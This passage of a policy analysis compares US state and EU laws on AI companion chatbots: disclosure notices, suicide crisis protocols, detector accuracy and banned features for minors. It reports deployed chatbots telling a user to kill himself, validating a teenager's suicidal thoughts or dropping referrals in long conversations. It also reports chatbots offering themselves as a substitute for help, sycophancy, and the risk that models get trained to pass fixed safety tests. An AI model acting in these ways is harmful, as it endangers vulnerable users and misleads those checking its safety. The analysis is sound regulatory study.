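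The experiments closest to the question did not test a legal notice. In *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy* (2025), participants encountered a partner that appeared as either a chatbot or a human, expressed much or little emotion, and did so with or without non-verbal expression. These combinations made eight groups of about 30 people. The level of emotion clearly affected how far participants shared the partner's feelings (affective empathy) and the emotional support they gave (p < 0.001 for each).

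That difference did not depend significantly on whether the partner appeared as a chatbot or a human (p = 0.331 for affective empathy and p = 0.657 for emotional support). The chatbot label did not noticeably cancel the effect of emotional language, which fits the view that knowing the partner is a chatbot isn't enough. However, with groups this small, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. It also tested a label on a new partner, not a message that interrupts a months-long relationship.

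*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes a longer trial, which randomly assigned participants to chat with Replika or play word games. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the 183 participants did their assigned activity daily for 21 days, and the chatbot had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships. Within the chatbot group, people with a stronger wish for social connection anthropomorphised Replika more, and those who anthropomorphised it more reported larger effects on their dealings with other people.

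This suggests that a notice would have to change how human the companion feels, which is harder than correcting a factual mistake. The trial didn't test whether any notice can do that, and it didn't randomise how human the chatbot felt, so the link may not be causal. Four weeks after the study, the word games had proved more habit-forming than the companion. That result counts against legislating on the assumption that a typical companion user needs interrupting every hour.

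Research on disclosure and trust gives further reason for doubt. Frei and Sparzynski cite the "ELIZA effect", named after a 1960s chatbot whose users attributed emotions to it even when they knew it was a program. They also report studies in which knowing that a chatbot was artificial made people, particularly socially anxious people, trust it more and disclose more about themselves. It also made the chatbot seem less unsettling.

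They therefore suggest that legislators consider limiting reminders to emotional or intimate conversations, rather than having them appear on a fixed schedule. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo, by contrast, think reminders are probably less harmful when the conversation is less emotionally intense. The two pairs share most of their premises but give nearly opposite advice about timing.

No published experiment seems to have randomly assigned users of AI companions to receive periodic reminders or not, though one would be cheap to run. An operator could remind different users at different intervals and compare how long they stay, how often they return and how they feel. From January 2027, state laws will create a rough comparison, because Washington will require hourly notices for minors while other states keep the three-hour interval. That comparison will disappear if operators adopt the hourly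 notice everywhere, as Gluck suggests some may.

The best reply to the critics is that their evidence comes from people who know they are talking to an AI, and not everyone knows this. The Washington legislature's concern about blurring was specifically about minors. According to *Technological folie à deux*, people whose mental health conditions affect their ability to tell what is real may face a higher risk that a chatbot will change their beliefs. *Anthropomorphic technology in everyday life* warns that chatbots may give people with mental health conditions a "false illusion of human help", and that some may not realise that a chatbot can't provide care in a crisis.

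Some products are also likely to confuse anyone about whether they are talking to an AI. On Linky, an app that resembles a dating service, Rauh and colleagues received unprompted messages from strangers who might have been people or AI characters. A sentence identifying the AI characters would tell users which they were talking to.

This reply supports a first notice much better than it supports repetition. One clear message, with a truthful answer whenever the user asks, imposes almost no burden and helps anyone who mistakenly thinks they are talking to a person. Hourly repetition is meant for people who have heard the message and lost sight of it. Some children may fit that description, but a banner seems less likely to persuade someone who is delusional. *Technological folie à deux* also lists social isolation alongside impaired reality-testing as a source of risk, so the people most likely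 to need reminders may overlap with the isolated users whom Laestadius and Campos-Castillo fear reminders will hurt.

Rauh and colleagues cite a 2025 survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17, in which as many as a third had chosen to discuss something important or serious with an AI companion instead of a person. These teenagers already knew they were talking to an AI, so the notice gives them no new information.

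### Whether companies show them

Vesala, Rauti and colleagues (2026) carried out the best available check of real chatbots in *Examining Transparency Requirements for AI-Based Chatbots and Websites*. They looked at the websites of Finland's 21 regional health and social care authorities and tested the chatbots on the 12 sites that had working ones. They asked each chatbot scripted questions about a cold, chest pain and medication, in Finnish and English, and recorded whether it mentioned AI to users. Only one did, in a greeting that introduced it as an "AI-powered" bot. The researchers often found it hard to tell whether a chatbot used AI, and sometimes whether they were dealing with software or a person.

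Only one of the twelve chatbots in the study by Vesala and colleagues gave a notice, and it was one of the two that appeared to use generative AI. The other ten seemed to follow fixed rules, and software of that sort may fall outside the Act's definition of AI. The research was also done before Article 50 applied, so the result doesn't show widespread disobedience. The study is more useful for showing why a simple duty can go wrong. Article 50(1) places the duty on the provider, but a regional authority that buys a chatbot and customises it may become a provider itself. Vesala and colleagues found it unclear how an authority would know this, so the authority and the seller could each reasonably expect the other to add the notice.

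Complying with the notice duty takes little work when one company controls the whole product. *Engaged AI Governance* (2026) describes a company that checked its own chatbot feature against Article 50(1). The team concluded that the feature complied because it had a name that alluded to a well-known chatbot, a familiar AI icon, and an opening message warning that AI can make mistakes. The check and its paperwork took about two hours. Regulation theory would predict such a light workload, since the duty is close to a fixed rule.

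However, the company assessed its own compliance, and did so before the Commission published its guidelines. These require providers to tell users explicitly that they are talking to an AI. A warning that AI makes mistakes implies this but doesn't quite state it.

Neither study covers companion apps, where the duty matters most. Rauh and colleagues examined such apps, but to record features such as manipulative design and sexual content rather than to audit AI notices. New York's law has been in force for more than a year, but there seems to be no published audit of it.

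### A speaker, an agent and a frequent visitor

All these laws seem to have been written with a person typing into a chat window in mind. Other uses test them harder.

Smart speaker users won't see a written notice. New York allows a spoken one, and the Commission recommends an explicit spoken statement at the start, with reminders in longer conversations where appropriate, especially after an interruption. It doesn't accept a tone or chime alone. The Commission counts the first interaction separately for each person, which matters when a household shares a device. A child who joins halfway through a conversation will have missed the opening statement, and the device may not detect that a different person is talking.

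*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests a different kind of cue, a voice that does not perfectly reproduce the rhythm and intonation of human speech. Such a voice would continuously remind every listener that they are talking to an AI, without interrupting them. None of the laws compared here requires this, and companies have good commercial reasons to make their AI voices sound more natural.

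For smart speakers, whether the law requires a notice at all is a bigger problem than the notice's format. California and Washington exempt a stand-alone voice assistant only if it neither sustains a relationship with the user nor produces output likely to elicit an emotional response. Oregon exempts the device without that condition, according to Gluck's account of its text. If a manufacturer updates an old speaker with an AI model that remembers the owner's troubles and asks about them, the speaker loses its exemption in California and Washington and needs a notice if it meets the rest of the definition. In Oregon the same speaker remains exempt, because the exemption depends on the type of device rather than on what it does.

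The Commission's guidelines on notice also cover people who are contacted by an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. For example, a tenant might use an agent to email landlords and arrange viewings. The tenant knows that it is an AI, but the landlords have no account with the operator and never agreed to anything. The agent has to disclose that it is artificial and name the person it is acting for, which it can do with a label at the top of the email. If the provider can't predict whether the agent will reach a human, it must design the agent to identify itself whenever contact with a human is reasonably likely. Since the first interaction counts separately for each person, a landlord's colleague who joins the thread later should get a notice too.

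Article 50(1) requires no notice if the tenant properly reviews and sends each email the agent drafts, because the landlord is then corresponding with the tenant. The Commission adds that the mere possibility of human review doesn't count. This distinction is sensible, but the landlord can't tell whether an unlabelled email came from a tenant who read the draft carefully or from an agent that unlawfully omitted the notice. Outsiders can therefore check compliance much less easily than they can with a banner in an app.

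The state companion laws mostly don't cover the landlord. New York requires notice to "a user", and a booking agent is unlikely to meet the state's definition of a companion anyway. California's SB 243 refers instead to a reasonable "person interacting with a companion chatbot", so a misled landlord might qualify if the email came from a general-purpose assistant that counts as a companion chatbot. The legislature probably didn't intend that result, and a court might well reject it.

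The interval rules are hard to apply to frequent short visits. Suppose someone opens a companion app for ten minutes at the start of every hour from 8 a.m. through 7 p.m., for a total of twelve visits and two hours of use. The number of notices depends on whether each visit is a new interaction or a continuation of the last one, and Gluck notes that California's law doesn't specify how long a pause must be to restart the interval. The table gives the minimum number of notices for the day. The figures for SB 243 count only the timed reminders, because that law sets no time for the initial disclosure.

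| Law and user | If each visit is a new interaction | If the visits form one continuing interaction |
|---|---|---|
| New York, any user | 1 | 4 |
| Washington, adult | 12 | 4 |
| Washington, minor | 12 | 12 |
| California SB 243, known minor | 0 | 3 |

In Washington, SHB 2225 required a notice "whenever the user engages in a new session", in addition to one at the beginning of the interaction. The act that the Legislature passed omits the line about new sessions, so an operator could argue that a new session doesn't always begin a new interaction. The Commission's guidelines are no clearer, because one paragraph allows a single notice before a person's first interaction with the system, while another calls for at least one at the start of each session.

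For a user who returns every hour, twelve identical notices a day reliably produce banner blindness, while a single morning notice is no more than someone who visits once would get. Reminders timed within a conversation are designed for long sittings, but this user's possible dependence shows in the number of visits. The time limits in SB 1119 already use a better measure, a child's total minutes per day, which they count separately from session length. A legislature could likewise require a notice after each hour of total daily use, however the user divides it up.

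## Crisis referral requirements

An operator can show an AI notice to every user, but to make crisis referrals it must detect who may be suicidal, judge how serious the danger is, refer the person to help, and decide what to do if the danger continues. State legislatures have specified the referral in some detail and left most of the rest to operators. That was a sensible place to start, but tests from autumn 2026 suggest that chatbots now handle the referral better than the other steps.

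### A condition of operating

New York's Article 47 bans AI companions that lack a protocol for making "reasonable efforts" to detect and address self-harm and suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide, with or without intent to act on them). California's SB 243 requires an operator to prevent its chatbot from "engaging with users" unless the operator maintains a crisis protocol, and Oregon similarly bars access without one. Tobey and colleagues observe that states usually make the crisis protocol, unlike their other requirements, a precondition for offering a chatbot.

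An operator with no crisis referral protocol breaks the law with every conversation it hosts. The rule is less strict when a protocol exists but fails. New York requires reasonable efforts, so missing one user doesn't prove a violation. In California, an operator could argue that it "maintained" a protocol even though its chatbot missed a particular message.

Making a protocol a condition of operating also suits products that change. The requirement applies continuously, so an operator that replaces its model still needs a protocol, and nobody has to decide whether the update was a substantial modification. But none of these three laws requires the operator to test whether the old protocol works with the new model.

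New York's requirement concerns what the user says, while California and Oregon also require the protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about or encouraging suicide. This matters in cases like the one described in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1988* (2026), an analysis of a later bill, where an AI companion told a man to kill himself. When he complained, a company representative replied that the company didn't want to "censor" the bot.

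California's SB 243 oddly lists the crisis referral as one way of "preventing the production" of suicidal content, even though displaying a hotline number does not stop the model from generating a harmful reply in the next turn.

The table compares the main provisions. People can reach 988, the US suicide and crisis lifeline, by phone, text or online chat.

| Law or proposal | Detection | Referral | If the danger continues or grows |
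|---|---|---|---|
| New York Article 47 | "Reasonable efforts" | To crisis services such as 988 | Nothing specific |
| California SB 243 | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation | To crisis services, including a hotline or text line | Nothing specific |
| Oregon SB 1546 | "Evidence-based methods" | To 988, with contact details and a link; a youth line is an alternative for under-25s | Further intervention based on "clinical best practices and expertise" |
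| California SB 1119 (children) | No method stated | "Timely in-service support" with a clear referral | For a credible and imminent threat, notify a linked parent or offer direct access to 988 |
| Colorado HB 26-1263, with draft rules | Evidence-based methods, with clinical scales as examples | To crisis services | Escalation for "repeated or severe crisis indicators" |
| California AB 1988 (proposal) | Analysis of context, not keywords alone | Warning with 988 contact options | After a second crisis expression within 72 hours, suspend the chatbot until a human reviews the case |

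According to Tobey and colleagues, several states extend their protocols beyond suicide and self-harm to eating disorders, severe emotional crises or violence towards others. Operators then have to detect these risks as well.

### Finding the users at risk

The statutes contain little detail on how to detect a suicidal user. Tobey and colleagues mention Hawaii's requirement of "evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation but overlook the same phrase in SB 243, which doesn't name any methods. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, OpenAI uses automated classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists to find content that breaks its rules, and staff may review the flagged content.

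Any system that detects suicide risk will miss some people who hint at suicide without mentioning it, and will wrongly flag some novelists, grieving relatives and students writing about *Hamlet*. A detector's *sensitivity* is the share of at-risk users it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of other users it does not flag.

Suppose a chatbot has a million users, of whom 0.15%, or 1,500, are at risk. A detector with 90% sensitivity flags 1,350 of them and misses 150. If it also has 99% specificity, it wrongly flags 1% of the remaining 998,500 users, or 9,985 people. Only 12% of the 11,335 people it flags are at risk. The detector is quite accurate by ordinary standards, but false alarms outnumber true ones by about seven to one because so few users are at risk.

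The 0.15% matches a figure that OpenAI released with *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). IET's *OpenAI reveals data on ChatGPT users showing signs of crisis* reports that 0.15% of the users active in a given week, or 1.2 million of about 800 million, have conversations with "explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent". heise's *ChatGPT* gives the same percentage as a share of conversations, which would be a different quantity.

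The match is less close than it looks, however, because OpenAI counted only people who expressed planning or intent explicitly, and they are the easiest to detect. The 0.15% leaves out people at risk who only hint at it, so the true share is probably higher and a real detector's sensitivity probably lower. The share may also differ on a companion app that attracts lonely teenagers. The next table changes the assumptions, still for a million users.

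| Share at risk | Sensitivity | Specificity | Correct flags | Missed users | False flags | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% | 90% | 99% | 1,350 | 150 | 9,985 | 12% |
| 0.15% | 70% | 99.9% | 1,050 | 450 | 999 | 51% |
| 1% | 90% | 99% | 9,000 | 1,000 | 9,900 | 48% |

Whether 12% is acceptable depends on what a flag triggers. If it only displays a hotline number, about seven people see a message they don't need for each person who may need it, which seems worthwhile. If it alerts a parent or the police, nearly 10,000 false alarms would be unacceptable. An operator should therefore use a sensitive detector for the message and a much stricter one for anything intrusive. None of the laws compared here sets a minimum sensitivity or specificity.

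The Colorado Department of Law's proposed *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* come closest to requiring such numbers. Alongside their yearly referral counts, operators would have to report the share of referrals that went to users who actually expressed suicidal ideation or self-harm risk. In the first row of the table, that share is 12%. An operator that wanted to report a higher share could switch to the stricter detector in the second row and report 51%, but it would then miss 450 at-risk users instead of 150. Operators would also have to explain how they identify cases they failed to detect, but they could choose the measure. Requiring an estimate of missed cases would remove much of the incentive to switch to the stricter detector.

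### Judging how serious the danger is

Colorado's draft defines an evidence-based method as one that researchers have validated and tested for reliability, validity, sensitivity and specificity. The draft's examples include the Columbia-Suicide Severity Rating Scale, the Ask Suicide-Screening Questions and the ninth question of the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire. The list is open-ended, so an operator could use a better method if one appeared.

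However, these tools were made for people answering questions, and a chatbot mostly has to infer risk from what the user volunteers. A scale that works well in a clinic may work badly when software applies it to a passing remark. An operator could train a classifier to sort messages into the scale's categories, but the operator would then have to validate the classifier too.

Alternatively, the chatbot could ask the scale's questions. That would be close to conducting a clinical assessment, and the findings of California's AB 1988 describe companion chatbots as unsuitable for that purpose. Colorado's draft doesn't specify which approach to use.

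The laws also differ on what should trigger a stronger response. Suppose a 16-year-old tells a companion chatbot on Monday that she sometimes wishes she could disappear. On Tuesday, in a new thread, she says she wants to die. On Wednesday, she says she intends to kill herself that night. The chatbot detects all three messages and refers her to 988 each time.

New York's law and SB 243 require nothing more on Wednesday than on Monday. Oregon requires additional intervention when a user "continues to express" suicidal thoughts after a referral, so its additional duty probably begins on Tuesday. Colorado's would too, because the draft defines repeated indicators as ones that "recur throughout a user's interactions" with the service. Under SB 1119, the stronger duty presumably begins on Wednesday. It applies only once the operator "determines" that there is a credible and imminent threat, so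 operators have some reason not to look too closely for one.

AB 1988 would have based the required response on the number of credible expressions of intent or desire to harm oneself. Suppose a girl sent one such message on Tuesday and another on Wednesday about harming herself that night. The first would have triggered a warning and the second a suspension of the conversation. If she had sent only the Wednesday message, it would have triggered only a warning. A count is easy to apply and check, but it doesn't account for how serious each message is.

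Separate threads matter particularly on companion apps, where a user may confide in one character and then another. Colorado's draft defines a "continuous" interaction as one that can run across several threads or chatbot profiles, but that definition governs the timing of AI notices. For crises, the phrase about a user's interactions with the service seems to cover multiple threads and profiles too.

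An operator can't recognise repeated mentions of self-harm if it discards earlier conversations, and both Colorado's draft and SB 1119 require memory to be off by default for minors. The text of SB 1119 published by CalMatters avoids much of this conflict by excluding information "necessary to ensure the child's safety" from its definition of memory. Colorado's draft has a similar exception for data kept to safeguard a minor. An operator may therefore keep a record that a child mentioned self-harm, even if it can't use the rest of the conversation.

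### The referral message

Oregon specifies its message most precisely. The Oregon Legislative Assembly's act requires a referral to 988 with contact information and a hyperlink. If the operator identifies the user as under 25, the chatbot may instead offer a youth line, where trained young people help others their own age. Lines for Life, which runs such a service, describes how it championed the bill in *Governor Highlights Oregon Law Requiring AI Companion Apps to Connect Teens*.

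California and New York give operators a wider choice of crisis services, which is useful if one closes or a better one opens. Oregon partly allows for such changes by defining the 988 lifeline to include one run by a successor agency.

Most leading chatbots seem to reliably refer users to human help when they explicitly disclose suicidal thoughts. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) reports a September 2026 audit in which each chatbot completed 150 scripted conversations, 2,550 in all. The simulated user disclosed passive ideation (such as a wish to be dead), active thoughts of suicide, or an intention to act. Every conversation included a referral to human help, and in 2,542 of them (99.7%) the chatbot's first reply included one.

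A survey of real users found a much lower referral rate. Healthier Colorado (2026), an advocacy group that supported Colorado's bill, cites a nationally representative study in *JAMA Network Open* in which more than 40% of young Americans who had used generative AI for mental health advice had never been directed to professional help or crisis resources. The two results are compatible because many people who ask for advice about anxiety or a break-up aren't in crisis and need no hotline. The survey also relied on users' experience, presumably over a longer period and with older models, while the audit's script stated the danger outright.

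Operators can improve their responses quickly. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it had retrained ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to heise, the updated model responded as OpenAI wanted in 91% of about 1,000 difficult test conversations, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI set both the test and the definition of a good response, so the figures are more useful for comparing the versions than for judging either one. A single update can change a crisis protocol this much, in this case for the better, while the operator's legal duty stays the same.

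### What happens after the referral

People in distress often turn down help. In the September audit, the simulated user kept declining, and the researchers counted how many refusals each chatbot received before it stopped recommending outside help. Chatbots persisted longer when the danger was greater. A stated intention to act was associated with persisting through 1.26 more refusals than passive ideation (95% confidence interval 1.06 to 1.46). The odds that the chatbot would raise the referral again after the user changed the subject were also about ten times as high.

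The chatbots that persisted less with referrals also tended to present themselves as the user's support, with a strong correlation (Spearman's ρ = −0.80). This is troubling because a chatbot can make a lawful referral and then, when the user declines the hotline, give them a reason to ignore it by saying "I'm here for you."

*DistressBench* (2026), from Scale AI, measures the quality of the whole response. Clinicians wrote the user's side of 718 conversations about suicide and self-harm and listed what a good reply to each should do. Of 25 frontier models, the best satisfied 88.4% of the weighted criteria and the median model 71.4%. Replies written by clinicians scored 98.7%, partly because clinicians also wrote the criteria.

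The benchmark distinguishes recognising a crisis from responding usefully to it. In 35.3% of the conversations in which a model met every recognition criterion, it still omitted at least one step that clinicians wanted for directing the person to help, a failure that better detection wouldn't fix.

Models scored lower on DistressBench's multi-turn conversations (68.5%) than on its single-turn ones (74.2%). The gap is modest, and the multi-turn conversations may have been harder for reasons other than their length.

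*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) gives examples of how a long conversation can go wrong. In its tests, a language model played users in crisis, including a teenage girl, in conversations with deployed chatbots. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in her opening message. By the eleventh turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro was describing her wish to escape through suicide as a "desire for peace" and suggesting distractions without a referral. By the twentieth, Grok 4.3 was giving crisis lines while also validating her suicidal thoughts. These examples come from a single run, so they show that such failures occur, but not how often.

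The Grok example is the most awkward for the laws. A compliance check that looked for a hotline number would have passed that reply.

SB 1119's rules on memory address this problem. Before an operator may give users aged 16 or 17 persistent memory by default, it must have controls against the "degradation" of its safety measures, which may include limits on multi-turn conversations. The bill's crisis protocol contains no equivalent requirement to test long conversations.

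### Three ways to escalate

In Oregon, "clinical best practices and expertise" determine how a chatbot should respond after an unsuccessful referral. Clinical guidelines for suicidal patients assume someone who can ask questions face to face, call a relative and arrange another appointment. There is no settled best practice for a chatbot whose user repeatedly refuses a referral. For now, Oregon's wording mainly requires operators to consult experts, but it could require more as research accumulates, without any amendment.

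Under California's SB 1119, an operator that determines that a child poses a credible and imminent threat to their own life must take at least one of two actions. The first is to notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's, and tell the child it is doing so, unless notifying the parent risks serious harm to the child. The second is to give the child streamlined access to 988 or an equivalent line, for example through the child's own device.

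The second option isn't much stronger than an ordinary referral. An operator could apparently satisfy it with a button that calls 988, even if the child has already declined to call. The button is also cheaper than notifying a parent and less likely to anger anyone. The statute gives operators another reason to prefer it, because notifying a parent triggers a duty to preserve the relevant conversations for at least three years. Offering the button doesn't seem to trigger that duty unless the operator learns that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves. Parents who expect a warning may not get one, because the operator can lawfully offer the button instead.

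There are still reasons not to make parental notification mandatory. Some children are in danger from their parents, and others would stop confiding in anyone if they expected their parents to hear about every dark remark. SB 1119 requires operators to tell children with linked accounts in advance that a parent may be notified, which is fair to the children but may lead some to hide what they are thinking. With a detector like the one in the worked example, mandatory notification would also alarm many families needlessly, unless the operator applied a much higher threshold for imminent danger.

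AB 1988, the Preventing AI User Self Endangerment (PAUSE) Act, would have gone furthest. The version Assembly Member Gail Pellerin introduced in February 2026 required a 20-minute pause when a user repeated or escalated a crisis expression. In April she replaced the timed pause with human review. After a first credible crisis expression, the chatbot would warn the user and display 988 contact options. After a second within 72 hours, it would stop conversing until a human moderator had reviewed the messages and chosen a course of action under the operator's own policy.

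Two crisis expressions are better evidence than one. If each user sent two relevant messages and the worked example's detector made independent errors, it would flag 1,215 of the 1,500 at-risk users twice, but only about 100 of the 998,500 other users. About 92% of the suspended users would then be at risk, up from 12%. But the errors wouldn't be independent, because a novelist whose dark chapter is wrongly flagged once will probably be wrongly flagged again. The real figure would therefore be somewhere between 12% and 92%.

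More seriously, the bill set no deadline for the human review and required no clinical training for the moderator. A suicidal person might be cut off at night from the only conversation they were having until an untrained employee reached their case. The operator could then close the account, but the person might simply continue elsewhere. According to the committee's analysis, OpenAI banned a Canadian user's account after flagging her posts about gun violence but did not alert the police. Eight months later she killed eight people, and OpenAI discovered that she had opened another account.

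The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2026), a technology trade group, raised a different objection, warning that such a prescriptive approach could stop companies from adapting their safety practices to new guidance and technology. The bill's history gives this some support, since Pellerin abandoned the 20-minute rule within two months. The final version was rigid in requiring the suspension, but it left both the detection method and the moderator's decision to the operator.

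The bill met little resistance in the Assembly, clearing two policy committees by 14–0 and 16–0, according to the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1988* (2026). It reached the Senate in May, but GovBuddy's *AB 1988* (2026) shows that its author had all three committee hearings scheduled for June cancelled, with no further action by 3 July. The two-year session has since ended, so the bill has very probably died.

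### Whether a referral leads to help

None of the tests above followed anyone beyond the chatbot's reply, so they can't show whether referred users contact a crisis line. Supporters of AB 1988 largely assumed that human contact helps. Its sponsor, the crisis-care provider Didi Hirsch Mental Health Services, wrote that timely human intervention can reduce the risk of harm, "often within minutes", but the Assembly committee quotes no study to support this claim.

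Some of the most relevant evidence, a 2019 trial on the peer-support app Koko, predates today's chatbots. Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock used a classifier to find users who seemed to be in crisis. The app offered them crisis services, and a randomly assigned group also received a short automated exchange about what might stop them from using those services. Among people who answered a follow-up, the exchange increased reported use by 23%. Fewer than half answered, and people may misreport what they did. Still, the result suggests that some people who would not act on a phone number alone would accept help if the app did slightly more.

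Researchers also find it hard to establish whether the call itself helps. Callers often report feeling less suicidal by the end of a call, but there is usually no comparison group, because a crisis line can't refuse to answer some callers for an experiment.

Operators could fill part of this gap with little effort by counting how many users tap the link to 988 and randomly varying the wording to see which version more people use. The annual reports that several states require cover the number of referrals, and Colorado's draft would also cover their accuracy, but neither measure shows whether users followed the referrals.

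### A minimum or a substitute

The obvious worry about a mandatory hotline message is that operators will treat it as all they need to do. The message costs little to add and shows that the company did something, but the chatbot can still handle the rest of the conversation badly or drop a difficult subject. The tests support part of this criticism. Referrals appeared in 99.7% of first replies, but the median score on DistressBench was 71.4%, so the presence of the message reveals little about the quality of the rest.

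However, they don't show that the message *causes* poor handling. That would require comparing the same chatbot with and without the duty, which nobody seems to have done. The audit's correlation is even slightly in the opposite direction, since the chatbots that kept recommending outside help were less likely to offer themselves as a replacement for it.

The rule sets a minimum that anyone can check, which remains a good reason to keep it. A small companion app built on a cheap model may not perform as well as the chatbots in the audit, and a state can show that a referral is missing with a few test conversations. But when nearly every chatbot passes, the check no longer distinguishes good ones from bad ones, so an operator shouldn't get much credit for passing.

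The September audit also suggests that outsiders can check more than the message. It used a script to test what happened after repeated refusals, and an inspector could do much the same. Open-source tests exist too, including VERA-MH. *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026) compares VERA-MH's ratings with human judgement. A state could require operators to run such tests after each model update, with long conversations and users who decline help, but let them choose how the chatbot responds. It would need to change the scripts regularly, because operators would soon train their models to pass the old ones.

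## Banned chatbot behaviours and fixed limits on use

Crisis protocols cover users in danger, but much of what worries legislators happens in ordinary conversations, as when a chatbot flatters a child or makes it feel unkind to end the chat. New York's S9051B and California's SB 1119 both list such behaviours, but they treat occasional failures very differently, which matters because every language model fails occasionally.

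### New York's twelve features

Governor Hochul appears to have signed the final bill print unchanged. The state Senate's website lists that print as chapter 368 of the year's laws, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York Bans Unsafe AI Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026). The print and most news reports give the starting date as 1 January 2027, though Bot Mutiny found one report that gave 1 June. The wording could still change. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026) points out that New York's governor can use "chapter amendments" to alter bills the legislature has passed.

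Under the statute, a design feature is "unsafe" if it does anything listed in the table "at any point" during an interaction. The examples are illustrative, and a court might disagree with some of them.

| Banned in New York | What it could cover | Closest provision in SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Suggesting that the chatbot is a real or fictional character that is human, alive or has human emotions | Playing Juliet in a drama rehearsal | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
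| Implying a personal or professional relationship, or a position of authority | "As your tutor, I'd start with question two" | Simulating romantic interest; claiming a special understanding of the child |
| Personal opinions or emotional appeals, even when the user asks | "I prefer the first poem" | None |
| Flattery or sycophancy | "That's a brilliant question" | Excessive praise "disproportionate to the context" |
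| Unprompted questions or comments about the user's emotions | "You seem sad today" | Encouraging reliance on the chatbot for emotional support |
| Using health or personal information from an earlier session or from more than twelve hours ago | Remembering an allergy | Memory off by default |
| Deceiving minors about the chatbot being a machine without feelings | "They programmed me, but I really do feel things" | Claiming to be human, sentient, conscious or capable of emotion |
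| Other simulated companionship or deception that the attorney general identifies by regulation | Depends on the regulations | None |
| Promoting or facilitating suicide, self-harm, disordered eating, or drug or alcohol abuse | A fasting plan for an underweight teenager | Encouraging similar conduct, or harm to others |
| Encouraging secrecy, isolation or avoidance of help | "Don't tell your parents about us" | Discouraging the child from telling an adult; encouraging concealment |
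| Optimising engagement in ways that override safety guardrails | Continuing a dark role play to keep the user online | Discouraging breaks or suggesting frequent returns |
| Sexually explicit content or child sexual abuse material | Explicit role play | Obscene or sexual abuse material |

The flattery ban became broader as the bill advanced. The New York State Senate's *S. 9051* (2026), the version introduced in January, treated flattery as unsafe only if the chatbot prioritised it "over the user's safety". The enacted list drops that condition, so an operator can break the law through harmless flattery. Popular AI (2026), in *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, asks whether "That's a smart question" would count. The answer is still unclear because the statute doesn't define flattery.

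Other changes helped operators. Legislators removed a ban on chatbots using "I", "my" or "me" for themselves, which would have outlawed a large share of normal replies. They also removed promoting "substantial physical harm to others" from the list of banned behaviours, a change that is harder to explain.

A chatbot should easily be able to comply with the letter of the ban on personal opinions by rewording them. Instead of "I think your second paragraph is weak," it can say "Your second paragraph is weak." The new version no longer implies that a person is reading the essay, but it also sounds more certain, and a 12-year-old may be less willing to question it.

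The memory rule covers information about a user's health, well-being or personal life that the chatbot learned more than twelve hours ago "or in any previous user session". The twelve-hour limit therefore matters only when a single session lasts longer than that. The statute doesn't define a session, but a child who closes the app and comes back ten minutes later has probably started a new one.

Brinsa (2026), in *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care*, cites an example from the Future of Privacy Forum, a nonprofit focused on data protection and AI governance. A child mentions a peanut allergy, then asks the next day about a candy bar that contains peanuts. The law may stop the chatbot from using the earlier remark to warn the child. But the restriction covers only information "acquired from the user", so a parent could apparently enter the allergy in the account settings, and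 the chatbot could then use it every day.

At the signing, Hochul said chatbots could no longer "keep" sensitive information about a minor's health (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). But the statute restricts how a chatbot uses the information, and the memory rule doesn't stop an operator from storing it.

The memory rule also conflicts with crisis referral. A remark about suicide in an earlier session helps show how serious the danger is now, but it is also information about the user's mental health. Unlike SB 1119 and Colorado's draft rules, S9051B makes no exception for safety. However, it leaves Article 47 in force, and an operator could argue that the duty under that article to make "reasonable efforts" to detect suicidal thoughts permits it to use the remark.

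That argument has a weakness. Article 47's narrow definition of an "AI companion" requires unprompted emotional questions and memory, but S9051B bans those questions and much of that memory for minors. A children's version that complies with S9051B might therefore fall outside Article 47, and its operator could claim that it doesn't owe children an AI notice or a crisis protocol. A court might reject that claim if adults and children use the same underlying system, but the legislature could have prevented the problem by using the same definition in both articles.

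### Every user starts as a child

An operator may offer the banned features only if it doesn't know the user is a minor and has used an approved method to establish that the user isn't one. Unlike under SB 243, the operator therefore gains no advantage by not asking about age. Until the state's rules on age checks take effect, the operator may rely on a user's claim to be under 18 but not on a claim to be an adult. The New York State Senate's print also requires at least two age-check methods, one of which must either avoid government identification or keep the user anonymous to the operator.

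The Business Council, a New York employers' association, objects to this combination in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*. It argues that compulsory age checks contradict the bill's definition of a covered minor, which depends on the operator's "actual knowledge". But the two provisions are compatible. If an approved method wrongly classifies a 15-year-old as an adult, the operator has done the required check and doesn't know her real age, so it can apparently give her every feature the bill bans for minors. The ban is absolute only for users the operator knows are minors or hasn't yet checked.

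In New York, an operator can skip the age checks by removing the features for everyone. Adults would then lose role play with human characters and any chatbot that remembers their health problems. California offers a similar choice, but checking ages will often be easier there. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that operating systems will pass a user's age bracket to apps, although operators will need another method for many people who use a web browser.

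### Tutors and homework helpers

S9051B exempts some chatbots that serve a single purpose, such as customer service or "efficiency improvements or research or technical assistance", but only if they are "unable to respond" on other topics. The statute has no exemption for education. Few maths tutors built on language models could strictly meet the "unable to respond" condition, because a determined pupil can usually get one to discuss something else, such as a break-up.

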